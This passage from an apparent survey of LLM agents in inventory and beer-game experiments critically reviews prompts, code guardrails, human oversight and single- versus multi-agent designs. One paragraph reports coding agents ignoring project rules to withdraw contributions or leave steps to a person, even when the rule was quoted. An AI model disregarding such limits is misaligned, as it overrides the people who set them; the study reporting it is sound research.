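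Each agent's prompt has six parts:

- Role and goal: the agent's stage, and an instruction to minimise "the total cost".
- State: the lead time, the agent's stock and backlog, what its supplier still owes it, recent sales and the deliveries due.
- Demand: the distribution of customer demand, which all four stages receive.
- Downstream order: the quantity that the stage below has just ordered.
- Strategy: advice on how to order.
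- Answer format: one or two sentences of reasoning, then a whole number in brackets.

The strategy text opens with what Quan and Liu call the golden rule of the game:

open orders = expected downstream orders + backlog

Open orders are the agent's pipeline inventory. The rest of the text consists of heuristics. The agent should allow for the lead time, order before its stock runs out, spread large orders over several rounds and anticipate changes in demand.

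Quan and Liu ran five games with the strategy text and five without it in each of five demand settings. Rewards closer to zero are better, and standard deviations are in brackets. The last column, calculated from these figures, shows how far the difference could easily move by chance:

| Customer demand per round | Without strategy text | With strategy text | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
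|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | −156 (0) | −200 (0) | −44 | 0 |
| Random, 0 to 4 | −337 (43) | −378 (54) | −41 | 31 |
| Random, 0 to 8 | −350 (150) | −358 (50) | −7 | 71 |
| 0 to 4 for four rounds, then 5 to 8 | −488 (115) | −421 (225) | +67 | 113 |
| Normal, mean 4 | −173 (105) | −192 (99) | −20 | 64 |

The reward improved only with seasonal demand (fourth row). Quan and Liu conclude that GPT-4's own strategy is good enough in simple settings and that a hand-written one helps in more complex ones. But the seasonal gain is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Detecting a true gain of that size with 80% probability would take about 110 games per version. Detecting a true loss of the size seen with random demand of 0 to 4 would take more than 20 games per version.

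Four losses out of five are also inconclusive. If the strategy text had no effect, at least four of the five differences would still be in the same direction 38% of the time.

With constant demand, all five games with each prompt earned the same reward, so the difference between the prompts isn't random noise. However, five identical games give little more information than one. Quan and Liu also limited orders to 0, 4 or 8 in this setting to improve performance. A single mistake could explain the whole difference. If the factory ordered four unneeded units in round 1, storing them until the end of the game would cost 40.

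### What the golden rule leaves out

Quan and Liu print one complete prompt with GPT-4's reply. It is round 1, and the retailer has 12 units in stock, no backlog and nothing on the way. Customers will buy 0 to 4 units per round, or 2 on average, and the lead time is two rounds. (The paper labels this the constant-demand setting, but the printed prompt describes random demand.)

Under the golden rule, open orders should equal expected downstream orders. Open orders are zero, so the rule, taken literally, requires an order. Quan and Liu don't specify how many rounds of downstream orders the agent should count. Counting one round gives an order of 2, and counting the two rounds of the lead time gives 4.

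Under the order-up-to rule, the retailer would instead order nothing. An order placed now arrives in round 3, so the retailer's current stock has to last for three rounds. Expected demand over those rounds is 6 units, and the highest possible demand is 12. The inventory position is already 12, which is enough to cover even the highest demand.

GPT-4 ordered nothing. Its stated reason was that its stock would cover three rounds of maximum demand. The agent therefore made a good decision by departing from the rule in its prompt.

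Rearranging the order-up-to rule shows what is missing:

open orders = expected demand + backlog + (safety stock − stock on hand)

The golden rule omits the part in brackets. The two rules give the same result when the agent's stock equals its safety stock, provided both use demand over the same period. An agent that follows the golden rule never runs down a surplus or rebuilds lost safety stock.

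Suppose customers buy two units every round and the supplier always delivers. A retailer that keeps open orders at 4 will order four units every other round and end each round with 8 or 10 in stock. Its holding costs over 12 rounds are 108. A retailer that orders up to 8, which is three rounds of demand plus a safety stock of two, orders nothing until round 4 and holds only two units from round 5 on, so its holding costs over the same 12 rounds are 44.

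This fits the direction of the results. With low or steady demand, the chain starts with more stock than it needs, so a rule that preserves that stock should raise costs. In the seasonal setting, average demand rises from 2 to 6.5 in round 5, and extra stock becomes useful. But Quan and Liu don't report how often the agents' orders matched the rule, so the strategy text may have affected rewards in some other way.

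In the seasonal game described in detail, the distributor and the factory followed the advice to anticipate changes in demand but not the advice to spread their orders. Both tried to order large quantities in rounds 3 and 4, just before demand rose, and the factory ran out of stock.

An order-up-to rule can fail too if its target is wrong. Quan and Liu used one as a comparison policy, with its target set to each stage's production capacity of 20 units. In the printed example, that policy would order eight units, a worse choice than the golden rule's.

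### Which parts of the prompt mattered

An ablation removes parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. Quan and Liu did this for random demand of 0 to 4, again with five games per version:

| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| All parts, GPT-4 | −378 (54) |
| No strategy text | −337 (43) |
| No demand description | −349 (29) |
| No downstream order | −419 (36) |
| No demand description or downstream order | −379 (40) |
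| No request for reasoning | −370 (37) |
| No history of earlier rounds | −387 (11) |
| No strategy text and no history | −339 (47) |
| All parts, GPT-4o | −405 (35) |
| All parts, GPT-4 Turbo | −636 (195) |

In two pairs of rows, the only difference within each pair is whether the strategy text is included. One pair includes the history of earlier rounds and the other does not. Adding the text lowered the reward by 41 in one pair and 48 in the other. The average loss is 45, with a standard error of about 19, which is fairly good evidence that the text did harm in this setting.

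Quan and Liu's other results don't support all of their claims. They call the demand description essential, but the agents earned slightly more without it. They call the request for reasoning crucial, but removing it made almost no difference. Removing the downstream order lowered the reward by 41, although this could be chance. The choice of model mattered more than any part of the prompt. With the full prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's costs were about 70% higher than GPT-4's.

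### Rewording the goal

Long and colleagues tested a smaller change. They replaced the general goal of minimising total costs with a more specific one, which was to "minimize the weighted average of backlog and holding costs". The system costs for the 20-week beer game were:

| Model | General goal | Specific goal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 3,956 | −44% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7,093 | 4,734 | −33% |
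| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,758 | −15% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 2,620 | +22% |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 1,236 | +70% |

The weaker models benefited greatly, although the figure for GPT-4.1 mini is based on the starting cost that may be a copying error. Long and colleagues' own appendix contradicts their description of the effect on more advanced models as negligible. The small Qwen model, which had been the best player, lost most of its lead.

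That loss is too large to be chance unless the model's costs also became much more variable. If its costs varied by 26% of the mean, as Qwen-3 4B's did in the 25-week games, the increase would be more than seven standard errors. A similar estimate puts the changes for GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick at less than two standard errors, so the effect on these models is uncertain.

The new wording shouldn't have mattered to an agent that worked out its order from the costs. If the weights are the game's costs of $0.50 and $1.00 per case, the weighted average is the week's cost divided by 1.5, and the same orders minimise both. The prompt already listed the two costs, so the new goal added no information.

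The reworded goal may have helped GPT-4o mini by naming the two things to balance. It could also have shifted the agents' attention from the whole chain to their own stage, since the original goal could refer to either. Long and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately. In either case, the large changes suggest that the models' orders depend on the goal's wording as well as its meaning.

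### Telling the agent how to think

A designer who doesn't have a formula can ask the model to reason more carefully. Zhao and colleagues tried this in their newsvendor task, where a seller chooses how much to stock for a single period. Their prompt imitated "System 2" thinking, psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. With this prompt, Qwen-2.5-72B's anchoring factor fell from 0.70 to 0.255 when they described the task in terms of profit, and from 0.74 to 0.245 in terms of losses.

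That is a substantial improvement, which would raise the model's order from 115 to about 137 in the earlier example, where the best order is 150. But Zhao and colleagues report this result only for the newsvendor task. In their beer game, they tested shared information instead. The benefit may not carry over, since the models that did well on the newsvendor task tended to do badly in the beer game.

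Boussioux, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic Iterative Reasoning*, used the beer game to test a reasoning method in which a person guides the model through a structured dialogue and refines the prompt over several attempts. In 36-week games, GPT-4o agents with the resulting prompts ordered more steadily and had lower costs than ordinary GPT-4o agents. The gains were largest for the distributor and the factory, where orders usually swing most.

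Boussioux and colleagues also compared their method with step-by-step reasoning and with retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Step-by-step reasoning gave limited guidance, and the agents with retrieval struggled to apply the documents, so access to supply-chain knowledge was not enough by itself. The method's success is harder to interpret, because a person who corrects a model's reasoning about orders may also be teaching it a rule. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving another group of agents the same rule without the dialogue.

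### Knowing a rule and not following it

A correct rule in the prompt does not help if the agent works out the right action and then takes a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They had Gemma2 27B play a game with a row of buttons. Each button gives a random reward with its own average, and the player tries to get the largest total in 50 presses.

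A standard method for this game is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. The player first tries every button once, because they know nothing about the untried ones. After that, they press the button with the highest score, which is its average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks each time they press it.

Schmied and colleagues instructed the model to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet even when they did, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it pressed the best button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%.)

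These mistakes occurred when the rule required the model to try something new. In another experiment, a program first tried every button once, and the same model, Gemma2 27B, then performed almost as well as the UCB rule, so it could choose well between options it knew something about. This makes the result less worrying for supply chains, because an agent that follows an order-up-to rule doesn't have to experiment with unfamiliar actions.

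A similar conflict could still arise in the beer game. The forgetful retailer's shelf is empty in week 7, and an agent might correctly calculate that it needs only eight more cases but order 20 because the stories and advice it learned from present running out as urgent. Comparing the quantity in an agent's written calculation with the quantity it orders would show how often this happens. The comparison needs a correct rule, since the agent in Quan and Liu's example did better by not following the one it had.

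Training may close the gap better than instructions do. Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the smaller Gemma2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) on their own reasoning. The trained models explored more and lost less, but still explored too little. The 2-billion-parameter model did about as well as the UCB rule after training on 32,000 games played using that rule. So a small model could learn the rule from examples, even though a much larger one often failed to act on its own correct calculation.

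Gemma2 dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at acting on what they calculate, as GPT-5.6 Sol was in Malenfant's experiment on incentives. A model can also fail to act on its calculations because it has a different goal. Other models in that experiment understood the payoffs but still helped their partner at a loss to themselves.

### More detailed procedures

Companies often give agents written policies instead of formulas. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of making such a policy more specific in *τ²-Bench*. In the benchmark, a customer-service agent and a simulated customer have to fix problems with the customer's phone. The agent can change the account, but only the customer can change the phone's settings, so the agent has to guide the customer through some of the steps.

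The original policy already contained instructions for diagnosing and fixing faults. The alternative version set out the workflow for each type of problem in more detail. Barres and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on 114 tasks with each version, under three conditions:

| Condition | Effect of the more detailed policy |
|---|---|
| The agent guides the customer | Slightly more tasks solved |
| The agent controls everything itself | Slightly more tasks solved |
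| The agent guides the customer and already has the exact list of actions | Fewer tasks solved |

Barres and colleagues suggest that the workflow confused agents that already had the right sequence of actions. They didn't test this explanation, but it is plausible, because an agent with the complete solution learns nothing useful from the workflow and has to reconcile two sets of instructions. The same could happen in the beer game if the prompt gives a capable model a heuristic that conflicts with a good policy it would have used anyway.

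The more detailed policy recovered only a small part of the performance the agents lost when they shared control with the customer. With the original policy, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide the customer than when it controlled everything, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. An agent can learn the next step from a clearer procedure, but it still has to get another party to carry it out.

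Rewriting a policy can have a larger effect on a small model. In *Tau² Benchmark*, Hejman (2025) reports that subtle changes to the agent's policy raised GPT-5-mini's success rate on this benchmark by more than 20%.

### Searching for a better prompt

A program can also look for useful instructions by trial and error. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-OSS-20B in a set of grid-world games. Their program repeats four steps:

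1. The agent plays a batch of games with the current prompt.
2. A language model reads the records of those games and identifies what went wrong and which instruction to change.
3. Another call to the model rewrites that instruction.
4. The agent plays again, and the program keeps the new prompt only if the agent succeeds more often, both on those games and on a separate set.

On the hardest task, putting one object next to another, the agent's success rate rose from 8.3% to as much as 72.5%. This task accounts for 94% of the best version's average gain over all five tasks. On tasks where the agent already succeeded almost every time, the program found few or no improvements.

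Fernandes and colleagues also tested the program without the check in the last step, so it accepted every rewrite. It still found good prompts but didn't keep them, and later rewrites often made the agent worse again.

The models that analysed the games and rewrote the prompts also received a description of the game's rules, which the playing agent never saw directly. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from passing on these rules, rather than from learning by experience. Before any optimisation, adding human-written guidance about the tasks raised a single agent's average success rate from 29.3% to 58.5%.

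Rewriting a prompt can break a system of several agents. Zhang, Murtaza and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Data Flow Separation*, studied a team of agents that writes reviews of scientific papers. A leader sends sections to three workers, and a program uses the leader's reply to select which worker acts next. An optimiser that could rewrite the whole prompt damaged the instructions for that reply. None of the runs then finished properly, and the team's score fell from 31.0 to 0.

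Zhang and colleagues prevented this by keeping the reply format and the list of valid recipients in code that the optimiser can't change. The score then rose to 44.4. Most of that gain may have come from the more reliable format, because another system with a structured format scored 41.8 without any optimisation. A beer game agent must also return its order in an exact format, so an optimiser for its prompt would need a similar safeguard.

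In a supply chain, a search of this kind would need many games because results vary randomly. If a program compared two prompts over five games each, with rewards as variable as those in Quan and Liu, it would often keep the worse prompt by chance. The designer would also have to decide whether to judge a prompt by the agent's own cost or by the system cost, as in training.

### When a stated rule helps

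The clearest gains come from weaker models. The reworded goal nearly halved GPT-4o mini's costs but raised those of the small Qwen model, which already had a good policy. But a model can also be too weak to benefit. When Barres and colleagues supplied the exact list of actions, o4-mini gained more than GPT-4.1, probably because o4-mini was better at carrying out a plan. A rule therefore helps most when a model can follow a good policy but wouldn't find one by itself.

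The rule also has to be correct and complete. GovSim's universalization line met this condition because a program recalculated the safe catch from the current stock before every harvest. The golden rule did not, because it left out the stock on hand. A comparable prompt for the beer game would give the agent its inventory position, a suitable target and the instruction to order the difference. Neither Quan and Liu nor Long and colleagues tested such a prompt.

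Even a complete rule goes out of date when conditions change. Suppose a prompt tells the beer game's retailer to order up to 24 cases, as in the first example. That target was just enough when demand rose to eight cases a week. If demand rises to 10, the retailer needs 30 cases on order to keep up, so an agent that follows the rule exactly will have a permanent backlog of six cases and pay $6 for it every week.

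An agent allowed to depart from the rule might order more in response to the backlog, but it might also overreact. The designer could instead tell the agent to recalculate the target from recent orders. That would remove the permanent backlog, but it would bring back the bullwhip effect caused by forecasting.

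## When should a rule be enforced in code instead of stated in words?

An agent can overlook or misapply a rule in its prompt, but a program applies the same rule every time. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that a model follows a written constraint only with some probability, and that beyond a certain number, rules compete for the model's attention.

Agents seem least likely to follow rules that tell them to hold back. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on software projects with rules about AI contributions. When a project asked for disclosure, quoting the rule in the prompt raised compliance to as much as 77%. When the rules told the agent to withdraw its contribution or leave a step to a person, no agent complied unaided. One reason is that the agents opened the file containing the rules in only 12 of 347 unaided runs. But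 even when the prompt quoted the ban word for word, three agents never withdrew, and the fourth, running GPT-5.5, withdrew at most 10% of the time.

A limit on orders is a rule of this second kind, because it matters most when the agent's shelf is empty and it wants to order a lot. A designer can divide the work between the model and code in three ways:

| Arrangement | What the code does | What the model does |
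|---|---|---|
| Limit | Cuts any order above a maximum | Chooses the order |
| Recommendation | Calculates an order from a formula | Accepts or changes it |
| Code alone | Calculates and places the order | Nothing |

### What a limit does to one retailer

A limit in code is called a guardrail. Suppose a program caps the weekly orders of the forgetful retailer from the first example, and the wholesaler can always deliver:

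| Weekly limit | Largest order | Retailer's cost, weeks 5 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | $106 |
| 24 cases | 24 | $106 |
| 12 cases | 12 | $68 |
| 8 cases | 8 | $6 |
| 6 cases | 6 | $188 |

With a limit of 12, the variance of the retailer's orders falls from 70 to about 19. The wholesaler and every stage above it see smaller swings, so they have less to overreact to. The retailer still neglects its pipeline, but the mistake can no longer produce an order of 24.

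The limit of eight works so well only because it happens to equal the new demand. A limit of six would have looked generous in week 4, when customers were buying four cases a week. But after demand doubles, a limit of six adds two cases to the backlog every week, and the retailer ends up paying more than it would with no limit.

### The budget in the beer game

Long and colleagues gave each agent a fixed budget and didn't allow orders above the funds it had left. System costs over 20 weeks fell for all four models they tested:

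| Model | No budget | Budget | Change | Budget and current demand shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,351 | −39% | not given |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,608 | −25% | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 2,080 | 1,235 | −41% | 1,063 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 708 | −3% | 652 |

Llama 4 Maverick's standard deviation fell by roughly half, but only from 46% to 37% of the mean, because the mean fell too. For GPT-5 mini, sharing demand brought almost no further improvement once the budget was in place. With both changes, the small Qwen model had a lower average cost than the best of the eleven student teams, whose cost was 696.

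In 25-week games, the budget reduced Qwen-3 4B's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst game by 45%. The standard deviation fell from 26% to 12% of the mean. This made the model about as consistent as its post-trained version, but its average cost was still about 30% higher. The gain in 20-week games was much smaller, which may be because the games were shorter or because a different model played them, since it is unclear which Qwen model was used.

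The budget was twice total customer demand. Customers buy 144 cases in the 20-week game, so if one unit of budget pays for one case, each agent could order 288. The forgetful retailer orders only 176, so it would never reach the limit. A budget like this doesn't prevent ordinary overreaction and mainly stops agents that order far more than customers buy. This fits the results for Qwen-3 4B, whose worst-game figure fell more than its average. Unlike a weekly limit, the budget also allows one huge order early on.

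A real operator would not know total demand in advance. Suppose the operator expects four cases a week for 20 weeks and sets the budget at twice that total, or 160 cases. If demand doubles in week 5, the retailer can still order what its customers buy. If demand triples, the budget runs out after week 16. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a loose limit gives little protection and a tight one can block a necessary response, but they report results for only one setting.

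It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the enforcement. The prompt template has a slot for budget information, so the agents may have known about the limit and ordered more cautiously. Adding one condition that states the budget without enforcing it and another that enforces it without telling the agents would separate the two effects.

### A formula that recommends an order

A program can also recalculate its limit as demand changes. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, use an order-up-to rule with a limit of this kind:

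target = (L + 1) × average demand + z × √(L + 1) × standard deviation of demand

order = target − inventory position, but at most average demand + 1.645 × standard deviation

L is the lead time, and z sets the safety stock. The value of z rises with the profit on a sale relative to the cost of holding a unit. Suppose demand averages 100 with a standard deviation of 25, the lead time is four periods, and the profit on a sale is four times the holding cost. Then z is 0.84 and the target is 547. If the inventory position is 380, the retailer needs 167 more units, but the limit cuts the order to 141.

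They tested the formula on InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 cases in which one firm stocks one product. Of these, 720 use artificial demand. The other 600 use weekly sales of 200 H&M clothing products, and in these the model also receives a product description and the dates. Orders arrive immediately, after four periods, or after a random delay of one to three periods. In the random-delay cases, a quarter of orders never arrive. If the product is out of stock, the sale is lost. A score of 1 means the firm met all demand and never had stock left over, and a loss counts as 0.

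The results for Gemini 3 Flash were:

| Who does what | All cases | Steady demand, fixed delay | Rising demand, fixed delay | Random delay, missing orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.802 | 0.626 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.653 | 0.749 | 0.353 |
| Formula recommends, model decides | 0.538 | 0.771 | 0.761 | 0.385 |
| Model forecasts, formula decides | 0.501 | 0.780 | 0.791 | 0.218 |

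("Fixed delay" includes immediate delivery.)

Letting the model change the formula's order gave the best overall score, but that result depends on the cases with missing orders. When the delay was fixed, having the model estimate demand and the formula calculate the order worked best on average. When demand was also steady, the formula alone did best.

The model's weakness is clearest when delays are long and mistakes are expensive. With steady demand, a four-period delay and a profit per sale no larger than the holding cost, the formula scored 0.519 and Gemini alone scored 0.015. Gemini also barely responded to costs. When the profit on a sale rises from 1 to 19 times the holding cost, a firm should hold more stock and run out less often. The share of periods with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% with the formula, but only from 74% to 76% with Gemini alone.

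The model can correct errors in the formula's inputs, as it did for one H&M product, a strap top. The formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on their way. Gemini excluded several old shipments that had never arrived, which reduced the figure to 390, and ordered 210. In another case, demand was steady at around 100, but after sales of 122, 121 and 145, Gemini treated the increase as permanent. Sales in the next five periods were 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63.

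The comparison favours the model somewhat, because the formula is deliberately simple. It weights old and recent demand equally and keeps counting late orders, however overdue. Baek and colleagues reasonably argue that no single standard method handles all their demand patterns, but a few lines of code that stop counting long-overdue orders might recover much of what the formula loses in the last column.

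Grok 4.1 Fast showed much the same pattern as Gemini, but GPT-5 Mini did not gain from the combination. It scored between 0.458 and 0.461 in all three arrangements that involved it, and Baek and colleagues suggest that it tended to ignore the formula's recommendation.

### Adding a person

Baek and colleagues also had 69 people in a classroom manage three of the H&M products. Each person used a different arrangement for each product:

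| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Formula recommends, person decides | 0.466 |
| Formula recommends, model decides | 0.482 |
| Formula recommends, model decides, person gives advice every four periods | 0.464 |
| Formula and model recommend, person decides | 0.534 |

People did best when they saw both recommendations, read the model's reasons and made the final decision themselves. Giving the model occasional advice worked no better than leaving it alone. Participants often changed the model's orders in the same ways that the model changes the formula's. For a product whose orders sometimes went missing, they ordered more than the model suggested because it had not always detected the losses. The study covered only three products, so the size of the benefit could be quite different elsewhere.

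None of these tests involves a supply chain, so when Gemini treats noise as a lasting rise in demand, only its own firm pays for the extra stock. In the beer game, the stages upstream could amplify the larger order, so letting a model change the formula's order is probably riskier there.

### Code alone against language models

Quan and Liu do compare coded rules with language models in a full four-stage chain. They also trained small neural networks on the game by reinforcement learning. The stronger version, MAPPO, uses information from every stage during training. In the table, rewards closer to zero are better, and the GPT-4 row takes the better of the results with and without the strategy text:

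| Method | Always 4 | Random, 0 to 4 | Random, 0 to 8 | Seasonal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −156 | −337 | −350 | −421 | −173 |
| Order up to production capacity | −296 | −524 | −392 | −274 | −322 |
| Order up to 80% of capacity | −208 | −436 | −234 | −208 | −151 |
| Demand tracking | −360 | −412 | −265 | −422 | −232 |
| Best of eight coded rules | −120 | −383 | −234 | −208 | −151 |
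| MAPPO | −130 | −392 | −107 | −99 | −42 |

In Quan and Liu's main comparison, GPT-4 beats the order-up-to rule in four of the five settings. But the rule's target was the production capacity, 20 units or more, which wasn't chosen to suit the demand. In an appendix, they lower the target to 90% and then 80% of capacity, and each reduction improves the reward in every setting. At 80%, the rule beats GPT-4 in three of the five settings.

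GPT-4 still wins in the first two settings, where even a target of 80% of capacity, or 16 units, is too high because customers buy at most 12 over the three rounds that an order has to cover. With constant demand, the game's rules imply that a target of 12 would score exactly −120, better than GPT-4's −156. Quan and Liu didn't test a fixed target of 12, but the best of their coded rules sets the target at three times the last round's sales, which is also 12, and it scored −120.

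The comparison makes both the coded rules and GPT-4 look better than they are, because it uses the best of eight rules and the better GPT-4 prompt, both chosen after seeing the results. Each GPT-4 average comes from five games, compared with 100 for the other methods. Even so, the seasonal gap of more than 200 is large.

The trained networks did best in three settings, but they may have had an advantage there. The reward in those settings also counts sales and purchases, so running down stock before the game ends increases it. A network can learn this from the rewards, whereas GPT-4's prompt doesn't include prices. The networks also required far more preparation, because Quan and Liu trained them separately for each setting and kept the best of 20 configurations.

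In the beer game of Jiang and colleagues, a simple demand-tracking rule produced no significant bullwhip effect. Their trained networks amplified orders (p < 0.001), so replacing a language model with a smaller trained model doesn't guarantee steady orders. The demand-tracking rule also caps each order at the stage's capacity, which may partly explain why its orders were steady.

They present the lack of a bullwhip effect as a shortcoming because they want to model how people behave, but for a firm running a supply chain it is an advantage. However, they report no costs for the rule, and steady orders can still be expensive. In Quan and Liu's games, demand tracking did worse than GPT-4 in three settings and about the same in a fourth.

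A coded formula, even a bad one, also places the same orders in every run if customers buy the same amounts, so a chain that uses only such formulas has no agent bullwhip. A bad formula will repeat its mistakes, but a designer can find them by simulating thousands of games, which takes very little compute.

### Where a language model may earn its place

These results give little reason to let a language model choose the orders in a supply chain with steady demand and known delays. A suitable formula can calculate them from only a few figures that the program already has.

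Using a language model makes more sense when conditions change in ways that the formula doesn't cover. In InventoryBench, Gemini's forecasts raised the formula's score from 0.626 to 0.791 when demand was rising, and its ability to recognise missing shipments mattered even more. A model can also use text, which a simple formula can't. On the H&M products with fixed delays, Gemini's forecasts raised the score from 0.486 to 0.537, and its written reasons refer to the season for swimwear. A forecaster with several years of sales data could learn the seasons without a language model, but a new product has no such history.

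There is less evidence for unfamiliar structures, such as a chain that gains a second supplier. Jiang and colleagues argue that language models can adapt to new settings without retraining, but they tested only the standard four-stage chain. In an unfamiliar structure, a model may be more useful for setting up the problem than for choosing each order. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) proposes that the model turn a manager's description of the business into precise inputs, such as whether customers wait or leave when stock runs out, and that an optimiser calculate the policy. The paper uses the term "hallucination tax" for the efficiency lost when a model chooses the orders by unconstrained reasoning.

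A model could also write the ordering rule, an approach that *Automated Design of Inventory Policy with Large Language Models* (2026) explores. The designer can then test the rule in simulation before any firm uses it, and the program will follow it without sampling a new answer from the model every week.

The InventoryBench results suggest that in the beer game, the model should estimate demand and flag late deliveries, while code should track the pipeline, calculate the order and apply a limit. Forecasting would still cause a bullwhip effect, though sharing customer demand with every stage should reduce it.

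## When is a sequential task better left to one agent?

A designer can choose between one agent and several only if the task doesn't already require separate agents. A company that owns its factory, warehouses and shops could give each of them an agent, or it could let one agent see all the stock and place every order. Four firms that won't show one another their stock don't have this choice, because each needs its own agent.

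Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves in *PACE* that if no agent holds relevant evidence that the others lack, messages between them can't add any information about the right answer. The messages only add computation, which a single agent could use too. The proof covers agents that reason and talk but get no feedback from outside. Agents that search the web or act in a simulated world soon hold different evidence, because each sees the results of its own actions, so experiments are needed to find out whether several of them do better than one.

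### Five ways to organise the same work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, since revised) is the largest comparison. It covers 260 configurations, each combining one of nine models, a benchmark and one of five ways to organise the work. The models range from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

- Single: one agent does everything.
- Independent: three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
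- Decentralised: three agents work and debate for three rounds.
- Centralised: an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks what they return. (The orchestrator in the beer game only passed on facts.)
- Hybrid: a centralised team whose members can also message one another.

The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate, so −39% on PlanCraft means a fall from 56.8% to 34.6%:

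| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 34.9% | +81%, centralised | +57%, independent |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9%, decentralised | −35%, independent |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | +6%, decentralised | −11%, independent |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +2%, independent | −19%, centralised |
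| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2%, hybrid | −15%, independent |
| Step-by-step planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39%, hybrid | −70%, independent |

On average, using a team had almost no effect, but every kind of team did much worse than a single agent at planning. In PlanCraft, the agent has to craft an item in the building game Minecraft from the materials it holds, and each step depends on the one before. Performance fell by 70% when three agents planned without communicating and their plans were joined without choosing between them. This figure is the least informative, because joining separate plans this way rarely makes one good plan. Performance still fell by between 39% and 50% for the teams that communicated.

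### What a handover loses

A single agent keeps everything it has seen and done in one record. A team has to compress that record into messages. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, express the cost with a standard result from information theory, the data processing inequality. If Y is the right answer, C is the full context and M is a message written from that context, then:

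I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I(Y; C) measures how much information the context C contains about the answer Y. A message written from that context can't contain more information about the answer, and usually contains less.

A designer might split the beer game retailer's job between an agent that forecasts demand and one that places orders. If the forecaster reports only "eight cases a week", the ordering agent can't tell whether demand has been eight for months or jumped last week, so it can't judge how much safety stock to hold. Losses also accumulate over repeated handovers. If a needed fact has a 95% chance of being passed on at each handover, it has only about a 60% chance of getting through ten.

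Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts to be found in order. Their sequential team has a planner that splits the question into steps, workers that take one step each, and a final agent that combines the results. It had the same limit on reasoning tokens, the word fragments in which a model thinks, as the single agent. These are average accuracies over four models and two sets of questions:

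| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Debating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens, the models produce no useful reasoning, so the first row is of little use for comparing them. At 10,000, the debating team nearly caught up with the single agent, while the sequential team was still four points behind. Each debater works on the whole question, which suggests that dividing the steps hurts performance more than using several agents does.

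The inequality assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the sequential team did better than the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences, a milder and more realistic problem, narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't remove it.

Lost context may only partly explain the PlanCraft results. Kim and colleagues measured how often agents failed to use something they had already established. The rate was 16% to 25% for single agents and only 8% for centralised teams, so an orchestrator can apparently recombine information split between agents. One of their examples suggests that the work was divided needlessly. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the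 crafting to a third, although only the crafting job was necessary and every agent could already see the inventory.

### Did the teams have the same budget?

Teams that communicate take far more turns, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response:

| Organisation | Average turns | Success over all six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 47.7% |
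| Centralised | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues report that they matched the total reasoning tokens of single agents and teams, at an average of 4,800 per trial. This gives a single agent about 670 tokens per turn and a hybrid team about 110, which would leave the team little room for careful planning.

Other figures in the paper suggest that the match was incomplete. The single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a decentralised team could take 27 (three agents, three rounds, three steps each) and the agents in a centralised team could take 45. The centralised team must also have used about three times as many tokens as the single agent, since their success rates were nearly equal but the team had only about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens.

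Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out that an unequal comparison can still be conclusive if the single agent wins with fewer resources, because this shows that the team's extra work didn't help. When the team wins with more resources, the extra work may explain the win. The loss on PlanCraft is therefore solid evidence against those teams, but the gain on financial analysis is less certain, since a single agent with 45 steps might have closed part of the gap.

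Unequal budgets have made teams look better than they are in other comparisons too. In one experiment that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examines, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time. A vote over the five agents' opening answers scored 74.7%, so the debate used more computation than the vote and made the result worse. Across nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than single models that could answer repeatedly or had a matched budget.

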